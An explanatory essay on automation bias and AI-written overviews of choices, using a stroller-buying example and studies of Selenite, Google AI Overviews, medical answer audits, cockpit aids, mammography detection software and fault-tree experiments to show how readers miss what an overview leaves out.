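# Automation bias and AI-written overviews: will readers check for omissions and errors?

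## Automated decision aids, automation bias and overviews written by language models

Automation bias means using an automated aid's output instead of searching for and weighing information oneself. Psychologists named it in the 1990s while studying how people fly aircraft with computer assistance. It is now relevant to far more people, because many begin a decision by reading a summary of their options written by a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

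For example, a reader who is expecting her first child and knows nothing about strollers asks a chatbot what to look for in one. The reply has short sections on safety, comfort, price, weight and size, foldability, ease of cleaning, durability and maneuverability, followed by a comparison of four models. Nearly all of it is right, but it doesn't mention whether the seat reclines flat, which matters for a newborn, who cannot yet hold up its head. The claim under "foldability" that any stroller with "compact" in its name will fit in an aircraft's overhead locker is false, because makers use the word as they please and airlines set their own size limits. She buys a compact model with an upright seat, which she cannot use for the baby's first months and which does not fit in the locker.

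The case is invented, but its headings are real. *Selenite* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a research tool that uses the language model GPT-4 to list the criteria for an unfamiliar choice, and all eight headings appear in the tool's output for strollers. A criterion is something people use to compare options, such as price or safety. An overview is a language model's summary of the options in a choice and the criteria for comparing them.

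People want overviews to help them start on an unfamiliar topic. The eight people whom Liu and colleagues interviewed before building their tool said that they often felt lost at that stage, and one of them wanted "an intuition of what to care about". They had looked for this in ordinary web articles and complained that the lists there were subjective and incomplete, so missing criteria are not new to AI. But people who need an overview can seldom judge it, since a parent who knew enough to notice at once that the list lacks a line on newborns would have had little need for the list.

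### Omission errors and commission errors

A decision aid is a system that gives a person information, warnings or advice for a decision that the person still makes. Overviews, smoke detectors and programs that mark suspicious spots on X-rays are all decision aids. An autopilot is not a decision aid while it is flying the plane, because it acts by itself.

The terms for what goes wrong with such aids come from aviation. By the 1990s, airliners carried computers that calculated fuel-efficient routes, navigated and monitored systems for faults. The industry had installed them largely to reduce human error, but Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA, suspected that they also created opportunities for new kinds of error. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA's Ames Research Center, divides these errors into two types.

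A user makes an omission error by failing to notice or act on something because the aid did not mention it. The stroller buyer made one when she never asked about the recline. A user makes a commission error by accepting an aid's wrong advice or information, either without checking it or despite contrary evidence. The buyer made one when she trusted the overview about the overhead locker. She may never have opened the manufacturer's page, which lists the folded dimensions, or she may have seen there that the folded stroller was wider than her airline allows and trusted the overview anyway. Checking more would prevent only the first kind of lapse, because in the second she had already seen the evidence and gave it too little weight.

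"Omission" is ambiguous in this subject because writers use it both for a user's error and for a gap in the aid's output. A better name for the gap is a "missing item", meaning a relevant option, criterion or fact that the overview leaves out. The system has failed as soon as it produces an overview with a missing item, but the user may never make an omission error. For example, if the buyer's sister, who has two children, reads the same list, she will probably ask about newborns within a minute.

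A little arithmetic keeps the two apart. Coverage is the share of relevant items that an overview contains. Averaged over readers and items,

omission errors per relevant item = (1 − coverage) × share of missing items that readers fail to supply for themselves.

Suppose nine criteria matter to the stroller buyer and the overview includes all of them except a flat recline. Coverage is 8/9, or 89%. If seven in ten first-time parents would not think of the missing criterion themselves, the rate of omission errors is 1/9 × 0.7, or about 8%. Testing only the model measures the share of criteria it omits, but not the share of readers who would fail to notice the omission. Even the share omitted depends on the reader, because the parent of a two-year-old does not need a flat recline and might find the same overview complete.

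The word "because" in the definition also means that the aid must have caused the oversight. After an evening of reading shop pages, the buyer might have forgotten about the recline even without an overview. In that case the overview failed to help her but did not cause her oversight. Telling these cases apart requires comparing people who had an aid with people who had none, which is why Skitka's group set out to do so.

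*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), a study of the summaries that appear above Google's search results, uses "omission" in another sense. It applies the word when a summary contains a claim that the cited page does not address, which is nearly the reverse of a summary leaving something out.

### Complacency and over-reliance

Automation complacency is monitoring an automated system less than the situation warrants, so that its failures go unnoticed. The term describes how people use an aid, whether or not an error results. A buyer who skims the eight headings without wondering whether they could be wrong is complacent even when the headings are perfect. Researchers usually treated complacency and automation bias as separate subjects until Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed them together in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and proposed a common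 explanation in terms of attention. They noted that complacency affects experts as well as beginners.

Over-reliance is relying on an aid when doing so makes the decision worse than the one the person would have made without it. Without the list of eight criteria, the buyer might have looked at little besides price and color. In that case even a flawed list improves her choice overall, though it misleads her about aircraft. People also sometimes ignore an aid that would have helped them, which engineers call disuse.

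Automation bias, in the sense of letting an aid's output replace one's own search, is therefore not necessarily foolish, since nobody can research everything. Other definitions assume that the reliance is a mistake. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. That fits the buyer's disregard of the folded dimensions she saw, but it fits the recline poorly, because there she had no contradictory information to discount. The report does, however, also count overlooked problems among the effects of the bias. The first definition covers both cases and leaves open whether the reliance was a mistake.

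### What kind of aid an overview is

Decision aids alert users to conditions or recommend responses, and many do both. When oil pressure falls, for example, a cockpit aid may light a warning lamp, and it may also display an instruction to shut down the engine. An aid that fails to alert the pilot can lead to an omission error, while a false alarm or a bad instruction can lead to a commission error.

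An overview acts as a kind of alert, because each heading marks something as worth the reader's attention. A reader can easily assume that anything not listed doesn't matter. A pilot can more safely draw the same inference from an unlit warning lamp, because engineers decide in advance which conditions will light it and the pilot can learn what they are. The stroller list came with no such specification, so a reader can't tell from the list whether a missing criterion is unimportant or the model failed to produce it.

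Aids also differ in how much of the decision they cover. Engineers commonly split the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing a response and carrying it out. An information aid, such as a weather map or a table of stroller weights, covers only the first two. A recommendation aid extends to the third and names a choice. The difference matters for automation bias because someone with a table of weights still has to work out what to do with it, whereas someone told "buy this one" can do so without looking at anything else.

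On this scale, overviews look like information aids. The stroller reply named no winner, but its choice of criteria partly determines which stroller the buyer picks. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the buyer has narrowed the choice to two strollers, scores each out of ten on every criterion, and adds up the scores.

| Criterion | Compact model | Full-size model |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 8 | 5 |
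| Weight and folding | 9 | 4 |
| Comfort | 6 | 9 |
| Durability | 6 | 8 |
| **Total** | **29** | **26** |
| Suitability for a newborn | 1 | 9 |
| **Total with this criterion** | **30** | **35** |

An overview can change which model comes out ahead without a false sentence or explicit advice. The compact model wins on the four criteria that the overview contains, but it loses when the missing row about newborns is added, even though the other marks stay the same. The order of the criteria can have a similar effect. If comfort and durability came first and the buyer therefore counted them double, the full-size model would win by 43 to 41 even without the row about newborns.

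Real buyers do not add up marks like this, and for a newborn a flat recline is closer to a requirement than a feature that earns marks. Overviews also influence some readers more than others. A reader with firm requirements will take what she wants from an overview and skip the rest, but a reader who has no criteria of her own yet will compare products by the criteria it lists. For the second reader, the overview is something between an information aid and a recommendation.

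### How many people read them

Google's AI Overviews are the most widely seen summaries of this sort. In May 2026 the company's chief executive, Pichai (2026), said in *I/O 2026* that they reached more than 2.5 billion people a month. AI Mode, Google's conversational search, reached more than a billion. Two months later Pichai (2026) said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that the company had combined the two into a single search experience.

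These are counts of people who see a product, and much of what they see is not an overview in the sense used here. A summary of last night's match, for example, compares no options. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending American queries through Google in March and April 2026 and got an AI Overview for only 13.7% of them. Queries phrased as questions produced one 64.7% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the rest. Someone who types "what should I look for in a stroller?" is therefore much more likely to see an AI Overview than someone who types "stroller sale", and, unlike the buyer with her chatbot, does not have to ask for it.

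### The gauges and the sources

Pilots can check an automated aid against reliable instruments in front of them, but readers of overviews have no equivalent. Skitka's group used a simplified cockpit on a computer screen, with simulation software that NASA's Ames Research Center had developed. The aid's messages appeared in the upper left quarter of the screen, directly above four gauges, and a map of the route filled the lower right. The researchers told participants that the aid could give wrong instructions or miss events altogether, but that the other instruments were always accurate. Participants could therefore check the aid conclusively by looking at a gauge.

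Checking an overview means comparing it with sources or knowledge that do not depend on it. A Google summary appears as prose at the top of the page, with its sources present only as links. Scrolling down to the ordinary results may not show those sources either, since Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the web domains cited in the summaries appeared nowhere on the first page of results. To check the sentence about overhead lockers, the stroller buyer has to leave the overview, find the folded dimensions on one site and the airline's limits on another, and compare them. The information she finds may be out of date or written to sell strollers, and no researcher has assured her that it is always accurate.

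Unlike a pilot, someone reading an AI-written overview before a purchase is not flying an aircraft at the same time. She can take a week to decide, and she can phone her sister. The cockpit findings therefore cannot establish whether she is more or less likely than a pilot to check, because checking takes her more effort but she has far more time to do it.

The two situations differ even more when an item is missing. An oil-pressure gauge still shows the pressure when the aid gives no warning, and the pilot knows the gauge is there. The overview has no equivalent. Checking its sentence about lockers can show the buyer that it is wrong, but to learn about the flat recline she must search without knowing what to look for. A general buying guide might well mention it, but a search on any of her eight headings probably would not.

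## How an overview of options and criteria is made and where it goes wrong

Whether a stroller overview mentions newborns depends partly on how the software produces it. Google publishes little about how its AI Overviews work, but Liu and colleagues tested Selenite, a 2023 prototype Chrome extension built on GPT-4, and published its prompts, its lists of criteria and every criterion it missed. Selenite lacks the live search and citations of current products, but its steps still show clearly how a criterion can be left out.

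### How Selenite builds an overview

When the expectant mother opens a review of strollers, Selenite first identifies the topic. It sends GPT-4 the article's title and opening paragraphs and prompts it to describe what the article is about, then to give a search phrase that would find similar articles. GPT-4 generates ten answers, and Selenite uses the most common one, such as "best baby strollers", as the topic.

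Selenite then prompts GPT-4 for relevant, varied and "frequently considered" criteria for choosing a stroller. It uses a second prompt to get five more that differ from the first ones, are more diverse and may be just as important. Selenite repeats this until the list has about 20 entries, and GPT-4 ranks them by importance. A user who finds the list too short can request more criteria or type in her own.

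These prompts contain the topic but nothing about the reader, so GPT-4 has no information that this baby is not yet born. They don't contain the article either, so every criterion comes from GPT-4's training. Liu and colleagues had first tried to collect criteria from articles paragraph by paragraph, but the results were inconsistent and someone had to correct and merge them by hand. Asking for the whole list at once solved that problem, but the criteria no longer came with sources.

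Selenite gets the options from the article's text instead. GPT-4's knowledge ended in September 2021, so it could not have listed a stroller released in 2023. The researchers assumed that criteria go out of date more slowly than products do, which is reasonable for strollers but less so for software.

Finally, Selenite labels each paragraph of the article with the criteria it discusses. A smaller language model receives the paragraph and a sentence such as "This content discusses durability", and estimates how likely the sentence is to follow from the paragraph. Selenite shows the label if this estimate is above 0.96. The researchers chose this threshold so that the model would add wrong labels more often than it missed right ones, because they thought that losing information harms a user more than having to check an extra label. Selenite also tracks what the user has read and suggests further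 searches.

Several of these steps can lose a criterion. The first prompt asks for what people frequently consider, so a criterion that matters greatly to a few people is less likely to be listed. The limit of about 20 entries excludes others. Chance also affects which criteria appear, because GPT-4 can answer the same prompt differently each time. Liu and colleagues print two lists of 24 criteria for strollers, presumably from separate runs. Only one includes room for twins, and only the other includes the maximum weight the stroller can carry.

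### How much Selenite's lists left out

To test the lists, Liu and colleagues chose ten topics, five from their interviews and five from the review site Wirecutter. For each topic, they searched Google for the "best" product of that kind and took the first five results that were not advertisements. Two of the researchers noted every criterion these pages mentioned and merged the duplicates. The resulting reference lists averaged 19 criteria per topic.

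On average, Selenite found 95% of the criteria in the reference list (recall), and 80% of the criteria it gave were in that list (precision). It also found every option that the pages named.

The average reference list has 19 criteria, so a recall of 0.95 means about one missing criterion per topic. Selenite missed 10 of 189 criteria, but the omissions were unevenly spread across topics.

| Topic | Criteria in the reference list | Criteria that Selenite missed |
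|---|---|---|
| Deep learning frameworks | 25 | Release date, growth of the community, who uses it, who develops it |
| Sleeping bags | 19 | Easy to clean, easy setup |
| Time tracking tools | 20 | Intrusiveness |
| Hybrid app frameworks | 15 | Programming language |
| Tropical vacation spots | 15 | LGBTQ+ friendliness |
| Birthday gifts | 11 | Prerequisites |
| Washing machines, air purifiers, robot vacuums, baby strollers | 84 together | None |

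The reference list was longer than Selenite's for only one topic, deep learning frameworks, which are software libraries for building neural networks. The reference list had 25 entries and Selenite's had 20. Selenite's list matched 21 of the 25 only because some of its entries combined several criteria. "Compatibility", for example, covered programming languages, hardware and operating systems. An overview of fixed length will tend to leave out more when the choice is more complicated.

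Liu and colleagues argue that some of the missed criteria matter little. They doubt that people need a release date to choose a framework, and consider community growth close to "innovation", which Selenite did list. That is fair for a student experimenting for an afternoon, but a company that will depend on the framework for ten years has good reason to ask who develops it and who else uses it. Most travelers may not care whether a vacation spot is friendly to LGBTQ+ visitors, but for a gay couple it may decide where they go. Recall gives every criterion the same weight, so it doesn't measure how much a missing one matters to a particular reader.

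The reference lists also have gaps. The list for washing machines omits energy efficiency, so Selenite's precision fell for listing this sensible criterion. The researchers saw no sign that GPT-4 had invented irrelevant criteria for any of the ten topics, so the precision of 0.80 partly reflects criteria missing from the web pages.

Recall also doesn't count omissions that an overview shares with the reference list. Selenite's recall for strollers was 100%, yet neither its list nor the reference list has an entry for newborns. One of the two printed stroller lists mentions "adjustable recline positions" under comfort, but it does not explain that a newborn needs to lie flat. The criterion that the buyer in the example needed could therefore be missing without lowering the score.

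For example, suppose that 25 criteria matter for a choice and the five web pages mention 19 of them. If an overview contains 18 of those 19 and three of the other six, its measured recall is 18/19, or 95%, but its real coverage is 21/25, or 84%.

### What live search and citations change

Google's AI Overviews draw on retrieved web pages as well as what the model learned in training. According to Xu and colleagues, a version of Google's language model Gemini works with the company's search ranking and writes from these pages. The overview links to them so that the reader can check a claim, and the median overview in their sample cited eight. Because the system retrieves current pages, it can include a stroller that came out last week. But a criterion may still be missing because the retrieved pages do not mention it or because the model leaves it out when it condenses them.

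Xu and colleagues used another language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, to split 7,491 overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each claim with the text of the cited pages. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. For 7.0% of all claims, no cited page mentioned the claim, which the researchers call "omission". For 1.4%, the cited pages disagreed with one another, and for 2.7%, a cited page contradicted the claim. One overview, for example, described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, but according to its source the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

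The real rate of unsupported claims may be lower. The researchers did not collect text from social media and video sites, and the rate would fall to about 5.3% if those pages supported every claim that might rest on them. Weather forecasts also changed between Google writing an overview and the researchers fetching the pages. The results are weak evidence about strollers, because about half of the trending queries concerned sports and only 23 of the overviews answered shopping queries.

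An unsupported claim can still be true. Oumi, a company that makes software for checking AI-written text, tested AI Overviews on 1,609 factual questions with known answers. About 91% of the overviews contained the correct answer, but only 39% were correct and also had sources for every claim. According to TechSpot, Google called the test flawed because it considered the questions unlike real searches. The questions also differ from ones like "what should I look for in a stroller?", which has no single correct answer.

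### How often current models guess

A model that lacks a fact can admit it or guess. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced a test of this behavior, it argued that most tests encourage guessing because they reward right answers and do not penalize wrong ones. Its own test asks difficult factual questions and deducts points for errors. The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, also reports a "hallucination rate":

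hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it does not have the right one. In fall 2026, it was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. It was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

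These percentages are shares of the questions a model did not answer correctly, not of all questions. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, a rate of 59% means it gave wrong answers to about 24 of the other 40, and a rate of 11% means about four. The questions are also harder than most of what a stroller buyer would ask. But the rate differs widely between leading models and can change quickly from one model to the next. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

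Less guessing should mean fewer false statements, but it could also mean more missing items. Someone who asks a model a direct question knows when it has declined to answer. But if a model writing an overview is unsure whether a stroller suits newborns, it may leave the subject out, and the reader sees only a slightly shorter list. The test by Artificial Analysis cannot detect such omissions, because each question is about a specific fact. A model could avoid the problem by listing in the overview what it could not establish.

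### What medical overviews leave out

The most detailed recent evidence on missing content comes from medicine. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, sent Google 3,611 health questions in September 2026 and obtained 3,474 usable overviews. The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI test for which physicians listed what a good answer to each question should include and avoid. For example, an answer might earn points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, or lose points for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. The language model GPT-4.1 graded the overviews. In a check against physicians' grades, it agreed with the physicians slightly more closely than they agreed with one another.

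The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy but only 21.6% of those for completeness, which covers the key steps, caveats and warning signs that a physician would expect. Missing content accounted for 89% of the lost accuracy points. Errors accounted for the other 11%, or about five of every 100 points available, so the accuracy score does not mean that almost half of what the overviews stated was wrong.

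Physicians had named inaccurate or potentially harmful claims to avoid for 2,065 of the questions, and 22.2% of the overviews made at least one such claim. The overviews did much better at recognizing emergencies, referring people to care with appropriate urgency in 94.9% of 413 cases.

The completeness score probably makes the overviews look worse than they are. The physicians wrote their requirements for chatbot answers, which are somewhat longer than Google's overviews (283 words on average). A reader may prefer a short answer that leaves out some of what a physician would add. But longer overviews did not score much higher, so length is unlikely to explain the whole shortfall.

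Overviews with citations earned about the same share of the points for accuracy and completeness as those without, 39.2% against 40.4%. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Gemini may write largely from its training, as GPT-4 did in Selenite, or that it may write first and look for matching sources afterwards, but they could not tell which explanation was right. If either is, links under a list of criteria are weak evidence that a person or program searched for criteria missing from the list.

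They also estimated that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the cited statements, whereas Xu and colleagues had found support for about 95% of claims in the health category. The two groups used different checking software, and the HealthBench questions were longer and more complicated than trending searches. A single error rate for AI Overviews would therefore mean little without a description of the questions used to measure it.

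*Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, by Hu, Baumann and colleagues, is closer to the stroller buyer's situation. It examined 1,508 queries about baby care and pregnancy. According to Agnoli and colleagues, the audit found that the vast majority of the overviews left out basic medical safeguards.

### Why missing items are harder to count than false statements

A reader can check an overview for false statements by taking a sentence and looking for evidence about it, but to find missing items they must first decide what a complete overview would contain. Physicians did this for each HealthBench question, and the overviews that Agnoli and colleagues graded had to meet 41,180 separate requirements. Few people would pay experts to do that much work for an overview of strollers.

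The number of omissions found also depends heavily on what counts as one. For *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators examined 192 summaries that Llama 3.3, an older open model, had written of conversations between people and chatbots. They found that 29.7% of the summaries skipped at least one whole turn of the conversation, while 73.4% lacked at least one detail. The researchers call the second standard extremely harsh, since a summary is supposed to leave things out, and note that what is necessary depends on the user. Whether a statement is false depends much less on the user. For example, a summary that turns a steak and mushroom recipe into a steak and tofu recipe is wrong for everyone.

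Studies that combine different kinds of fault into one figure can hide how often something was left out. Security Management's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust* describes a 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union in which journalists evaluated more than 3,000 answers to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and major inaccuracies in 20%. The journalists also judged whether each answer gave key context, but the 45% figure combines this with sourcing, accuracy and the separation of fact from opinion, so it does not show how often context was missing.

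When it is easy to check whether a list is complete, items often turn out to be missing. In a study by Xu and colleagues, two people compared 100 overviews with Grok's lists of the claims in them, to see whether Grok had extracted every claim. Only 1.7% of the extracted claims were faulty, but Grok had missed about 17% of the facts in the overviews. The annotators could establish the complete list by reading a short text from beginning to end, whereas the criteria for choosing a stroller are not all in one text.

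Without a complete list of criteria, researchers can still estimate its length from the overlap between two incomplete lists. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by tagging and releasing one catch and then counting the tagged fish in a second. Selenite's lists averaged 22 criteria and the reference lists 19, with about 18 on both, so the estimated total is 22 × 19 ÷ 18, or about 23. The two lists together already contain about 23 different criteria, which suggests that almost nothing is missing from both.

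That conclusion would be too optimistic, because the method assumes that the two lists are independent. GPT-4 learned from web pages much like those used to make the reference lists, so a criterion that reviewers seldom mention is likely to be missing from both. A sixth review page would probably omit it too.

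## Missing what the aid does not mention

A missing criterion does no harm to a reader who thinks of it herself. Experiments on older decision aids give some idea of how often people notice what an aid leaves out. The most useful ones compared people who had an aid with people who did not, in cases where the aid omitted something people could have noticed on their own.

### Six silent events on a simulated flight

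*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested 80 undergraduates on NASA's simplified cockpit. Each student flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. Students steered continuously, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to press the right button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on the map or a gauge entered its red zone. There were 100 of these events in all. A gauge returned to normal after ten seconds, so a student who had not noticed it by then missed the event.

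Half the students had an aid that announced these events and indicated which button to press. It was right for 88 of the events, gave no prompt for six and was wrong on six. The other students had only the map and the gauges.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). The scoring was lenient, since pressing any button, even the wrong one, counted as noticing the event.

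The aid still raised the total score, as the averages in Skitka's report to NASA show.

| Average number handled correctly | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events that the aid announced correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Six events on which the aid was silent | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| Six events for which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.08 | 6 |
| **All 100 events** | **88.67** | **83.68** |

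The rows for the 12 faulty events are calculated from the average numbers of errors. Students without the aid had no wrong instructions to follow, and their total adds up only if the six events with wrong instructions all count as correct. Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted them, and only one student followed none.

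The aid thus helped its users catch about 11 more events but led them to miss about six others. According to the abstract of the 1999 article, the unaided students outperformed the others, which is true of the silent events but not of the total. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported the 41% and the 3% as a cause for alarm and left out the totals, so its readers could not have known that the aid helped overall. Whether it helped enough depends on what the events are, because the score weights all 100 equally. If one of the silent events were an engine fire, catching it would matter more to a pilot than catching the 11 others.

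Blind trust in the aid does not explain the misses. Every student with the aid remembered that the gauges were always accurate. Afterwards, these students estimated the aid's reliability in announcing events at 81% on average, when it was actually 94%. Yet they missed two in five of the events it did not announce.

It is less clear whether the most distrustful students did better than the rest. Skitka writes that students who rated the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but the correlations in the report's table show the opposite. Performance certainly varied between people, since about half of the 144 students in another experiment with the same simulator missed none of the silent events.

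### Cancers without a mark

Students using a joystick are in a very different situation from a parent with a free evening. Specialists who read mammograms, the X-rays used in breast screening, are closer to the parent in one respect, because the image stays in front of them while they decide whether to recall a patient for more tests. Some use computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious spots on the image. They are supposed to examine the X-ray before looking at the marks, so in principle the marks can only add to what they have found.

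A British trial with 50 mammogram readers found that one computer-aided detection program made no significant difference to their average accuracy. The program missed too few cancers in the trial to show how readers respond to such misses, so Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied this in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*. They assembled X-rays from 60 patients, 30 of whom had cancer. The program had marked the right place in only ten of the 30 cancer cases. In 11 it had marked only other places, and in nine it had marked nothing.

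Twenty readers went through the set with the program's marks and recalled 52% of the patients with cancer. The researchers had not planned a comparison, but the result was so low that they gave the same X-rays, without the marks, to 19 other readers, who recalled 68%.

| Patients with cancer | Recalled by readers with the program | Recalled by readers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer marked correctly (10) | 81% | 90% |
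| Marks only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| No marks (9) | 21% | 46% |

Some of these cancers were probably invisible to anyone. Six experienced readers looked at them again, knowing where each cancer was, and the researchers excluded six cases based on their answers. In the remaining cases, readers with the program recalled 33% of the patients with unmarked cancers, while readers without it recalled 54%.

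The comparison is still imperfect because the researchers did not randomly assign readers to the two groups. Readers without the program also did better on the correctly marked cancers, by nine points, although the marks should have helped the other group. That difference could be chance, but the readers without the program may have been better at spotting cancers or more inclined to recall patients. If the nine points measure that difference between the groups, the program could account for about 16 of the 25 points on unmarked cancers, and fewer if its correct marks helped at all.

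Studies in which the same people read with and without the marks avoid this problem. *Computer Aided Detection*, by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, describes one in which 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms twice. With the program, they found more of the visible cancers that it marked and fewer of those that it did not. Alberdi's group also went back to 5,839 reports from the 50-reader trial and looked at individual spots instead of whole patients. With the program, readers were more likely to notice a cancerous spot, and to judge it malignant, if the program had marked it, and less likely to do either if it had not. These effects were opposite, so the trial's averages had hidden them. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) describes the same rise in missed cancers when a detection program fails.

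A missing mark may lead a reader to search less carefully. She may also see the spot, be unsure about it, and dismiss it because it has no mark. The program's label warned against using it this way, but researchers have watched readers do it. The inference has some basis, because the program put about two marks on an average case, many of them false, and an image with none was more likely than most to be healthy. The lack of a heading on newborns could reassure the stroller buyer in the same way.

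Readers also did not reliably notice that the program had become worse. Each set in the earlier trial had contained only one or two unmarked cancers, and the new set had nine. Ten of the 20 readers returned a questionnaire about the difference. Four of them thought the program had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful because fewer of them were distracting. An overview with fewer headings could make a similarly good impression.

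Expertise did not protect readers either. The program tended to miss the same cancers that people missed, so it helped least with the cases that readers found hardest. On these cases, it harmed the best readers' performance most, since a missing mark makes no difference to a reader who would have missed the cancer anyway. Alberdi and colleagues cite a similar finding that errors missed by spelling and grammar checkers did more harm to skilled writers than to less skilled ones. An experienced parent might likewise overlook something that an overview omits but that she would have remembered without it.

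### The missing branches of a fault tree

Pilots and radiologists have the missing item somewhere in front of them, but the stroller buyer has to think of it herself. A much older experiment tested whether people notice that a list is incomplete when nothing in view shows what is missing.

In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave college students a fault tree, a diagram that divides the possible causes of a failure into branches. This one showed why a car might not start. It had six main branches, each listing more specific causes, and a seventh for "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. Some students received a tree with three of the six main branches removed.

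A student who noticed the gap should have moved the missing causes to "all other problems", since batteries still go flat when the list leaves them out. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the averages.

| Share of starting failures | Full tree | Tree without starting system, ignition and mischief | Tree without battery, fuel and engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | – |
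| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | – |
| Other engine problems | 7.6% | 11.6% | – |
| Starting system | 19.5% | – | 35.7% |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | – | 34.3% |
| Mischief | 5.1% | – | 7.3% |
| **All other problems** | **7.8%** | **14.0%** | **22.7%** |
| What "all other problems" should have been | 7.8% | 46.8% | 61.1% |

The students gave "all other problems" only about a third of the share it should have received, even though they had been told that the categories probably did not cover every possibility. Most of the missing share went to the branches they could still see, and the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. This suggests that a reader of an overview may overlook a missing criterion and give the listed ones too much weight. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start.

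The researchers repeated the test with car mechanics who had about 15 years of experience. Those who saw a pruned tree assigned 21.5% to "all other problems", when it should have been 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues considered the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics allowed for about half of what was missing and students with the same tree for less than a third. But only 29 mechanics took part, so the difference is uncertain. In later experiments reported in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), people who knew more about the subject came closer to the right answer but still allowed for less than was missing.

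People may adjust so little for three reasons. The first is availability, the tendency to judge something as common when examples come easily to mind. People readily think of flat batteries when they see "battery", but "all other problems" brings very little to mind. The second is ambiguity, since people may file a missing cause under a branch that is still there. The third is trust that whoever drew the tree left out nothing important. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994) describes an experiment that separated these explanations. It identified availability as a broad threat to such estimates and found that ambiguity added to the problem in some cases.

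Trying to think of as many missing causes as possible could backfire in the experiments from 2000. People who had to produce many further causes gave a lower share to "all other problems" than people who had to produce only a few. Finding more causes was hard, and they took the difficulty as a sign that few remained. The people who judged this way were those who knew relatively little about the subject, as readers of an overview usually do.

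Unlike people reading an overview, the students given the fault tree estimated percentages and had nothing at stake. But the tree had a line for "all other problems" to remind them that the list might be incomplete, and the stroller overview had no such line.

### Shoppers and missing information

Consumer researchers call the same failure "omission neglect". People often form a firm opinion of a product from a few features without noticing that important information is missing. Kardes, Posavac and Gaffney (2026), in *Consumer inference and the illusion of knowledge*, add that noticing a gap does not always help, because people frequently fill it with a guess based on what they know, and the guess makes them more confident. The stroller buyer might realize that she has read nothing about newborns, remember that the compact model scored well for comfort and safety, and decide that it must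 be fine for a baby of any age.

Harvard Business Review's *Missing Product Information Doesn't Bother Consumers as Much as It Should* describes a series of experiments in which people were much too forgiving of information that the seller had deliberately withheld. In theory, a buyer should assume the worst about anything a seller doesn't disclose, since a seller with good news would have shared it. But people might not notice a gap, or suspect a motive behind it, unless something flagged it strongly. Readers of an AI-written overview have even less reason to ask what is missing, because a language model has no product to sell.

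People sometimes detect omissions unprompted. According to *Effects of Construal Level on Omission Detection and Multiattribute Evaluation*, they are more likely to do so when a decision is near and when they think about it in concrete terms. A woman who reads about strollers in her fourth month of pregnancy, under headings such as "comfort" and "durability", is thinking about a distant event in abstract terms. She would be more likely to notice that the text doesn't mention a flat recline, and to be bothered by the omission, if she pictured putting a two-day-old baby in the seat.

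A comparison table can expose some gaps but not others. If it gives the folded width of three strollers and leaves the fourth stroller's cell empty, the reader can see that something is missing. But if it has no row for suitability for newborns, the table looks complete because no cell is empty.

### How an overview can help on average and still hide what matters

These experiments suggest that an overview will make readers more likely to consider the criteria it lists and less likely to consider the others. A simple formula combines the two effects. Let

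- *r* be the overview's coverage,
- *a* the chance that a reader considers a criterion that the overview lists,
- *b* the chance that she considers a relevant criterion that it does not list, and
- *m* the chance that she would have considered any given criterion after doing her own research without an overview.

With the overview, the share of relevant criteria that she considers is

*r·a* + (1 − *r*)*·b*.

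Without it, the share is *m*.

Suppose that *r* = 0.95, *a* = 0.75, *b* = 0.10 and *m* = 0.30. The coverage, *r*, matches the average for Selenite's lists, and the other values are invented. The reader then considers 0.95 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.10, or about 72% of the relevant criteria, compared with 30% without the overview. If there are 20 relevant criteria, she considers about 14 of them instead of six.

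The overview leaves out one criterion in 20, and her chance of noticing that criterion falls from 30% to 10%. Among 100 such readers, 90 will overlook it. Seventy would have overlooked it without the overview, so the overview accounts for the other 20.

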